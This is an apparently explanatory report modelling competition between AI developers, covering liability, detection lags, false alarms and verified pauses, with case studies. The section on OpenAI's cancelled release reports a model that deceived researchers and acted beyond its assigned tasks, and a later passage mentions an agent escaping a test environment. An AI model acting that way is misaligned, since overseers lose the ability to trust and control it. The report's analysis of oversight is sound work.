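| Below 4 | Both release, which also maximises their joint profit |
| 4 to 4.9 | Both release, though both would earn more by waiting |
| 4.9 to 5.8 | Both release or both wait |
| Above 5.8 | Both wait |

In this model, a firm gains from its rival's catastrophe because the rival then leaves the market. Only private liability holds firms back, and it must be higher the more alike their systems are. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, in which case the firms share the market and an early start is an advantage. In the example, increasing ρ from 0 to 1 raises the value of releasing first from 0.16 to 0.20.

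The result also depends heavily on the first-mover advantage, which is disputed. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. If k were 55 percent instead of 75, the firms in the example would race only at liabilities between 4 and about 4.4.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

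When tests are imperfect, a firm can learn from its rival's release what its own test would miss. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 65 percent chance that both are unsafe, and a test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems. Let L = 1, with k and δ as before. If both firms release early, each expects a payoff of 0.025. If both wait, each expects 0.009. If only one releases early, it expects to lose 0.038, while the other watches the result and expects to gain 0.088.

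Waiting is the dominant choice for each firm here, but both would earn more if both released. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means going slow. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning that fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit.

They find three regimes when L and δ are both 1. With k at 75 percent, their formulas put the boundaries as follows.

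| Chance that a system is unsafe | Regime |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | Race to the bottom |
| 60 to 73% | Insufficient entry |
| Above 73% | No distortion: both wait, as they would if they coordinated |

The distortion that a regime is named for occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. Choi and colleagues also assume here that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the one they both prefer. If fear of missing out can lead them to the other one, races also occur in the insufficient-entry regime. The probabilities in the table are high because liability is low. An early release is profitable in itself up to a 50 percent chance of catastrophe with L = 1, but only up to 17 percent with L = 5.

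There may be too little entry for the firms' own good and still too much for the public's. If the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when both firms wait. In that case, a firm that waits only to let its rival take the risk still benefits the public.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a firm should pay for. If consumers gain C for every 1 that the firm earns, society's benefit from a safe system is 1 + C. A firm alone in the market then makes the same choices as society would if

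L = H / (1 + C).

If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should be liable for half the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm but received only half the benefit, it would be too cautious.

With two firms, this formula aligns their joint profit with the public interest, but each firm still wants to be first. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the first-mover advantage by supporting AI models that anyone can download. They also suggest giving academic researchers more data and computing power to make AI systems less alike. They think direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified where fear of missing out drives the race.

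Higher liability could also end the race. In the example with perfect tests, raising L from 4.5 to 6 would make waiting dominant. But if 4.5 was the formula's recommended level, a firm without a rival would then sometimes delay a system that people would benefit from having sooner. The model also assumes that the firm survives the catastrophe and can pay for it. It includes only two firms, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a larger market can lead developers to race at an expected loss.

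### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, traces the loss to a software update. A technician did not copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update switched it back on. After a change in 2005, the program no longer stopped when an order was filled, so it made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

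Knight bore most of the damage. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm, and it later merged with a competitor, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. The error also left some traders with worse prices and others with better ones, since the prices of 37 shares moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

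L can therefore be nearly as large as the firm, yet this did not make Knight careful. A $1,000 review by a second technician would have been worthwhile even if it prevented such a loss only once in 460,000 updates. Private losses encourage restraint only if a firm notices the risk. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The missing review also shows that some checks hardly slow a system's actions. A second technician would have looked at the servers before trading began, without delaying a single order. An automatic stop would have slowed trading just as little. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. A check on every action, such as a person reading each contract, makes the trade-off between g and safety much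 harsher.

We can't estimate e from one accident, because we don't know how many careless updates did no harm. The SEC also doesn't attribute the missing review to a race in its order, although the new code had to be ready for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day.

### Haste in structural biology

Better evidence that competition raises the error rate comes from scientists racing to publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied researchers who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each structure's quality by objective measures. Hill and Stein predicted each project's citations from facts known before it began, then compared projects near the top of the predicted range with those near the bottom. Scientists finished the projects with high predictions more than two months faster, and the quality was about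 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among researchers in publicly funded groups who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because promising proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists thought they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

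Later teams bore most of the cost of rushed work, so in the model's terms, L was small for the first team. Improving a poor structure usually takes a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such repairs since 1971.

The prize for speed was also smaller than many scientists believed. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier version of related work, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they lost some of the attention. According to an article by iSchools, a group of information schools, the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put their chance of being beaten at 27 percent and significantly overestimated both this chance and the harm it would do. Players act on the gain they expect, so a firm that believes g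 is 4 when it is really 2 will skip its check until L reaches 200, although 100 would be enough if it knew the truth. Accurate information about the prize could then be as effective as doubling the liability.

These scientists raced over months to produce new work, so they behaved more like AI developers than like firms with fast executors. Their behaviour supports the claim that competition lowers quality, but low-quality protein structures are weak evidence of how often hurried AI development would end in disaster.

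### Faster code and thinner review

Software firms provide the most direct evidence on AI executors, because coding agents already do much of their work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company reached this target, measured by the number of code changes merged into its software per engineer, in the tenth month.

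The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers covered about 84 percent of changes by the end. Yet changes that undid earlier ones, which are a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly as a share of the total.

This is evidence against a sharp rise in e, at least for mistakes that developers quickly notice and undo. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Even at a steady error rate, total errors grow with output. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made about 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reversals. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If one change in 100,000 caused a loss like Knight's, the 196,212 changes in the study would include only about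 two such changes.

Review thinned at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. Some of the burden of speed falls on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 percent of respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. A developer who submits more code gains from the extra output but doesn't bear the extra reviewing work, so that work is not part of the developer's own L.

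It is less clear how much firms gain from all this code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated from data on more than 100,000 developers that AI tools raised the number of code updates by 180 percent, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50 percent and releases of finished software by only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps did not rise. A firm that judged g by how much code it produced would therefore greatly overestimate g.

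Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review. These bottlenecks limit the gain from AI and make each remaining check more tempting to drop. If a change takes five days to write and one day to review, skipping the review shortens the job by a sixth. If AI cuts the writing to one day, skipping the review shortens the job by half.

Neither study measures g itself. The developers in the first study were trying to meet their employer's target, and the second measures output, not market share. Demirer and colleagues can also judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

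### OpenAI's cancelled release

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model due for launch in October, although its rivals had made no promise to do the same. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it was withholding the model because of safety concerns. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

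A company can therefore slow a release on its own, and it may do so partly to avoid private losses. Customers who let a model act without supervision would quickly blame its maker if it went beyond its instructions. But OpenAI may also have wanted to protect the public or avoid trouble with regulators, and its decision fits any of these motives. It may also have given up little advantage by waiting. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell.

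The cancellation is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. In the model of Choi and colleagues, every firm holds back a system that fails its test, even in a race to the bottom, because the failure proves the system unsafe. The harm from competition comes earlier, when it discourages firms from taking the time to test. OpenAI did test GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have done so while competing as hard as ever, and cancelling the release did not stop it from building the next model.

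## Detection delays and false alarms

Outsiders know OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra from the company's own confirmation. A company that secretly broke a promise to slow down would not confirm it, so its rivals would find out late, if at all. They might also wrongly suspect a company that had kept its promise. Both problems matter most in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint can last only if each side expects a breach today to leave it worse off later.

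### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, each contractor gets 5 if both check their offers and 2 if neither does, while a contractor that skips the check when the other does it gets 7. If they play only once, both skip it. Now suppose they compete repeatedly, and each keeps checking until it learns that the other has stopped, then never checks again. Let δ be the weight a contractor gives to a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 because contractors are impatient and the contest may end.

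The detection lag is the time between a player's secret change of speed and its rival's learning of it. If the lag is k rounds, a cheat gains 7 − 5 = 2 in each of the first k rounds and then loses 5 − 2 = 3 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if

δ^k ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 2) = 0.4.

With δ = 0.9, restraint is stable with a detection lag of 8 rounds (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43) but not 9 (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39).

These payoffs assume that the shared disaster lowers each firm's payoff by D = 20. If D is larger, restraint can survive a longer detection delay, because a firm gains less by cheating and loses more in the mutual race that follows.

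| Loss from a disaster (D) | Gain per round while hidden | Loss per round once both are fast | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 rounds |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 8 rounds |
| 30 | 1 | 4.5 | 16 rounds |
| 40 or more | none | not needed | any |

In the last row, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that expects its rival to check has no reason to cheat, even in secret.

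Rounds can last a minute or a year, so the delay that restraint can survive depends on how much weight the future has lost by the time the rival responds. Contractors who race to answer customers first may expect to compete for years, so they can tolerate a delay of several weeks. The race to build new AI systems may end much sooner. Suppose developers had the same payoffs once a year. If δ were 0.9 a year, they could tolerate a delay of more than eight years. But if there were an even chance each year that someone would win and end the race, δ would be at most 0.5, and they could tolerate a delay of at most about 16 months. A large prize for the winner would shorten the tolerable delay further.

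### When an alarm may be false

Often a firm can't see whether its rival is checking and has to judge by the results. A customer might complain about an absurd price, for example, but even a careful employee lets an absurd price through now and then. Let d be the chance of such an alarm in a round when one firm skips its check, and q the chance when neither does. If any alarm ends restraint for good, then restraint is an equilibrium when

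δ(d − q)(5 − 2) / (1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ 7 − 5.

The right side is a firm's gain from cheating once. Cheating also raises the chance of an alarm from q to d, and an alarm ends restraint, which loses the firm its future value. That value is 3 a round until a false alarm ends it, or 3/(1 − δ(1 − q)) in total. With δ = 0.9 and d = 20 percent, the left side takes these values.

| Chance of a false alarm per round (q) | Expected cost of cheating once | Does restraint hold? |
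|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | yes |
| 5% | 2.79 | yes |
| 10% | 1.42 | no |

The limit is about 7.6 percent. False alarms weaken restraint. An honest firm may suffer the punishment anyway, so honesty protects it less. Restraint is also likely to end sooner, so a firm has less to lose by cheating.

With no false alarms, the chance of detecting a cheat in each round, d, would need to be only 7.4 percent. A cheat would then go undetected for 13.5 rounds on average, well beyond the 8 rounds that a fixed lag allows. Unpredictable detection deters better than detection after a known delay because being caught early lowers a cheat's payoff by more than being caught late raises it.

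A more sensitive alarm catches more cheats but also flags more honest firms, so once it is sensitive enough to deter cheating, making it more sensitive mostly does harm. Suppose the contractors could raise d to 50 percent, but only by also raising q to 20 percent. The loss from cheating would barely rise, from 2.79 to 2.89, while restraint would last only 5 rounds on average instead of 20.

### Punishment that ends

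The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out a milder response to doubtful alarms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They modelled a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each member sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or just that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all members return to unrestrained production for a fixed number of periods, then cooperate again.

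In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members can work this out, but they have to start price wars anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

The contractors could do the same by skipping checks for N rounds after an alarm. Restraint then holds if

3δ(d − q)(1 − δ^N) / (1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^N)) ≥ 2.

With δ = 0.9, d = 20 percent and q = 5 percent, the punishment has to last at least N = 10 rounds. A false alarm comes after 20 rounds of restraint on average, so the firms spend a third of all rounds racing although neither has cheated. Each firm's average payoff, weighted by δ, is about 4.3 a round, compared with 4.1 if one alarm ended restraint for good and 5 if there were no false alarms. If q were 1 percent, a punishment of 5 rounds would be enough, and the firms would race about 5 percent of the time. At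 q = 10 percent, even permanent punishment can't sustain restraint, so limited punishment can't either.

Punishment in a dangerous race exposes everyone to the disaster, whereas a price war at least benefits the cartel's customers. When both contractors are fast, each round carries a 15 percent chance of disaster, so ten rounds of punishment carry an 80 percent chance of at least one. That risk may be tolerable if the marketplace can recover, but not if the disaster can happen only once. Punishment is also harder to reverse in the race to build. Contractors can start reading their offers again the next morning, but developers who have raced for a year will return to restraint with more dangerous systems than they had before.

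Investigating an alarm before punishing anyone may therefore be better. Suppose the false-alarm rate q is 10 percent, too high for restraint, but an inspection clears four out of five false alarms and mistakenly dismisses one in ten real ones. The chance of punishment falls to 2 percent for honest firms and 18 percent for cheats. What a firm loses by cheating rises from 1.42 to 3.66, and restraint becomes possible again.

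### Hidden models in the race to build

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, which gives rivals a reason to suspect hidden progress. In the pacing model, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also studied a version in which a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag L, and earns profits and creates danger only once it becomes public.

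Each firm limits its speed to match its safety work as long as its rival's releases are consistent with doing the same. Once they are not, it switches permanently to racing. A firm that cheats can therefore race for a time L before its rival responds. The resulting lead is permanent because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

In the earlier example, where safety advances at half of full speed and the hazard rate is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, secretly speeding up is worth

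0.417 − 0.072 · e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, this value is 0.345, the same as in a mutual race. It reaches 0.400 when L is 0.61, and at that lag the cheater's lead earns it about two and a half times its rival's profits. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
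| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | no limit |

When the hazard rate is below 0.5, both firms prefer a mutual race, so there is no restraint for better monitoring to enforce. When it is 1.0 or more, a firm that raced alone would be worse off even if its rival never found out. Transparency can determine whether firms sustain pacing only when the hazard rate is between these values. At a hazard rate of 0.8, for instance, firms that reveal their models 0.5 units of time after building them can't sustain pacing, but they could if an outside evaluator reported on their progress within 0.3 units. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. But such a commitment doesn't guarantee restraint, because under the looser definition of equilibrium they use here, both firms racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag.

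The assumption that a hidden AI model is harmless and useless until its release is doubtful. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, not a released product. A hidden model can also help its owner build the next one. A cheater's lead would then grow faster than in the game-theoretic model, and the tolerable detection lag would be shorter.

Stafford and Trager point out, though, that a leader can probably hide its discoveries only by forgoing commercial products based on them. They also found that the technology-sharing pact they model can prevent a race even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

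### Why knowing more can also raise the risk

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. This seems to be the opposite result, but their teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other later, so they can't use the knowledge to punish a breach. A leader that knows its rival's capability knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead, which is a lot if the rival is close.

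The two models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' teams get their capabilities by chance, so disclosure shows who is ahead and by how much, which can undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level and know it, so they can learn only whether a rival has sped up, and knowing this supports restraint.

Most real disclosures reveal something about both a company's compliance and its progress. A company that publishes its latest test scores shows that it is keeping to an agreed pace, but a rival may also learn from the scores that it is only slightly behind and decide to speed up. An evaluator with full access could avoid this by reporting only whether the company had kept its promise, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

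### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Computer chips are probably the easiest part of the race for an outsider to watch, because training a leading model takes a great many of them, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But an outsider who counts chips can't tell whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Companies can also learn to get more from the same chips. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

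Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures that only an insider could collect: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and wants them to check these figures.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has already tried something similar. It sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about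 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Scores on the main measure, a capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR was also uncertain overall and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

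This case suggests how hard it would be to detect cheating on an agreed pace, although nobody had promised METR a particular pace. METR published its estimate about a year after the acceleration began, but had been inside the company for only the last few months of that year. An inspector using this evidence to decide whether a developer had exceeded an agreed pace by half could easily have reached either answer. Permanent evaluators would notice a change sooner, but they would still have to separate it from noise.

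The public also saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable in a race, since details of how one company sped up could help others do the same. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. The arrangement therefore came close to reporting a company's conduct without revealing its position in the race, but a sceptical rival would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the key evidence.

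An outside reader can add a good deal to a company's own account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public statement may have been true, but a rival who relied on it would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

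The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The dispute over perplexity

A shared measure would make breaches of common limits easier to recognise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed that developers base such limits, like those Altman and Brockman propose, partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts what comes next, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, which developers track during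 the first stage of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements and accepted that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. Loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Developers can shift the figure through choices about training and test format. A cap on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

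Kaplan's examples support the first objection. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Similarly, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If a company sped up entirely through reinforcement learning, a perplexity test would be no more likely to raise an alarm than if the company had kept its word. In the false-alarm formula, d would equal q, so cheating would not increase the risk of punishment.

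Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would miss by comparing 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be just enough in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where safety advances at half of full speed. But Ivanov is unsure the result would hold once developers could improve their models only by other means.

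He also gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable.

Perplexity may be more useful for watching a company's pace than for setting a common limit. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss falls but not the loss values themselves. They can see that a company has sped up its pretraining without learning exactly how far ahead it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this more limited knowledge is less dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed OpenAI's publication and called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on.

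Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would leave fewer ways to cheat unnoticed but could produce more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly indicated a breach 2 percent of the time, and any one of them could trigger an alarm, honest companies would face a false alarm almost 6 percent of the time.

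### Whether anyone took time to check

An AI executor's speed is sometimes easy to observe. If a contractor's offer arrives three seconds after the customer's request, the marketplace's operator can tell that nobody read it. Such a breach can be detected almost immediately, so the threat of a response can deter even impatient firms.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a person read the offer, because software can hold an offer for ten minutes and then send it unread. The firm gains no speed over its rival, but it saves an employee's wages, and absurd prices still get through. A log of approvals isn't much better evidence, because a person can click without reading and a program can write the log. Switching off human approval is also harder to detect than building a data centre, which takes months and leaves traces, because a firm can do it in seconds and switch approval back on before an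 inspector arrives.

The marketplace could test whether a person is reading a firm's offers by planting mistakes in the queue. Suppose an employee who reads the queue catches nine out of ten. If nobody reads it, every planted mistake gets through. A firm that missed one might have been unlucky, but an honest firm would miss two in a row only 1 percent of the time. If the firm's software learned to catch the mistakes too, passing the test would show only that something was checking the offers for mistakes of that kind, not that a person was reading them.

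Armed forces are harder to test because their fastest systems may sit unused for years. The first sign that a state had stopped requiring an officer to confirm missile warnings might be a launch. There would then be no later round in which to punish the breach, so the threat of punishment can't deter it. Rivals have more evidence in cyber conflict because small attacks are frequent, and a counterattack that arrives within a second can't have waited for human approval.

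## How long a verified pause between two countries can last

Two governments could agree to stop building more capable AI and let inspectors check that both had stopped. The AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal of this kind, called Plan A, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The pause does not limit how fast existing systems act.

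Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when two rivals would voluntarily keep a verified pause. The answer depends on how much time each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development. Gan finds that this time shrinks during a pause even if neither country cheats, because both countries' computing power keeps growing.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

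Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. It might copy the leader's methods, for instance, or train its systems on the leader's outputs. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap in capability. If the gap is G when the leader halts, and the follower's own research adds a steady amount a each month, the follower catches up after

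(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumed a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. Both figures can be true only if the follower gets about 80 percent of its initial progress from diffusion.

For example, suppose the follower is 100 points and six months behind. It advances about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up. After six months the gap is still 31 points, and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. It needs another six months to close the gap.

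In Gan's full version, the follower's own research also speeds up over time, and the initial share from diffusion is 81 percent. This share is inferred from the two estimates because nobody has measured diffusion directly. The simple formula would give a share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

A leader can therefore pause alone for at most a year before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, but a mutual pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower's development stays dangerous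 after that, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan defines a breakout as a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time. Before any monitoring costs, the agreement game has these payoffs, with the leader's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
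| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one advances while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

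Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the countries pay for monitoring that uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window, w, while there is still time to act. The country that was cheated then restarts its own development, and both race. This threat is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the cheated country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

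If p is the chance of being caught in time, a secret advance is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This is no more than the 2.5 from cooperating when p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

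Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. If both governments certainly had these payoffs, neither would cheat, so this wouldn't matter. A government less sure of its rival's payoffs would want a higher chance of detection, but might not be able to afford it. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for still lets 51 percent of breakouts succeed. They could afford to reduce that to 10 percent only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

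### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore has the same gap to close but can close it faster.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
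|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries would cooperate until month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would accept the cost of enough monitoring. By month 24, for example, both would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for it.

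Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last longer, through month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in the example. By then, a follower that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Other changes would shorten the agreement. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

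The countries can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that too. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that reduction lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

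Gan solves the game separately at each review date and assumes that the payoffs stay the same. But two governments that expected the agreement to collapse at month 18.9 might value cooperation less at month 18, and each might want to restart first. Repeated renewal could instead strengthen the agreement by giving them more future cooperation to lose. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

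### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. That is shorter than the 6.89-month minimum, so no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the minimum falls to 3.45 months and an agreement can at least begin.

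When two countries have equal capability, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore also considers a breakout that is decisive only if it makes as much progress as full-speed development would in a certain number of months.

| Progress needed for a decisive lead | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
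| 6 months | never possible |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Roussel and colleagues found that two equal states could sometimes settle on a pause that slightly unequal states could not. However, their model leaves out the problem of detecting a secret advance.

### How much depends on the payoffs

Gan took the catch-up time, the lead and some of the risks from the AI Futures Project's judgements, but chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence to guide them. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 11 under the same formulas. If control were worth 2.5, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, so the threat to restart would be empty. The game would then be chicken, and better monitoring wouldn't help.

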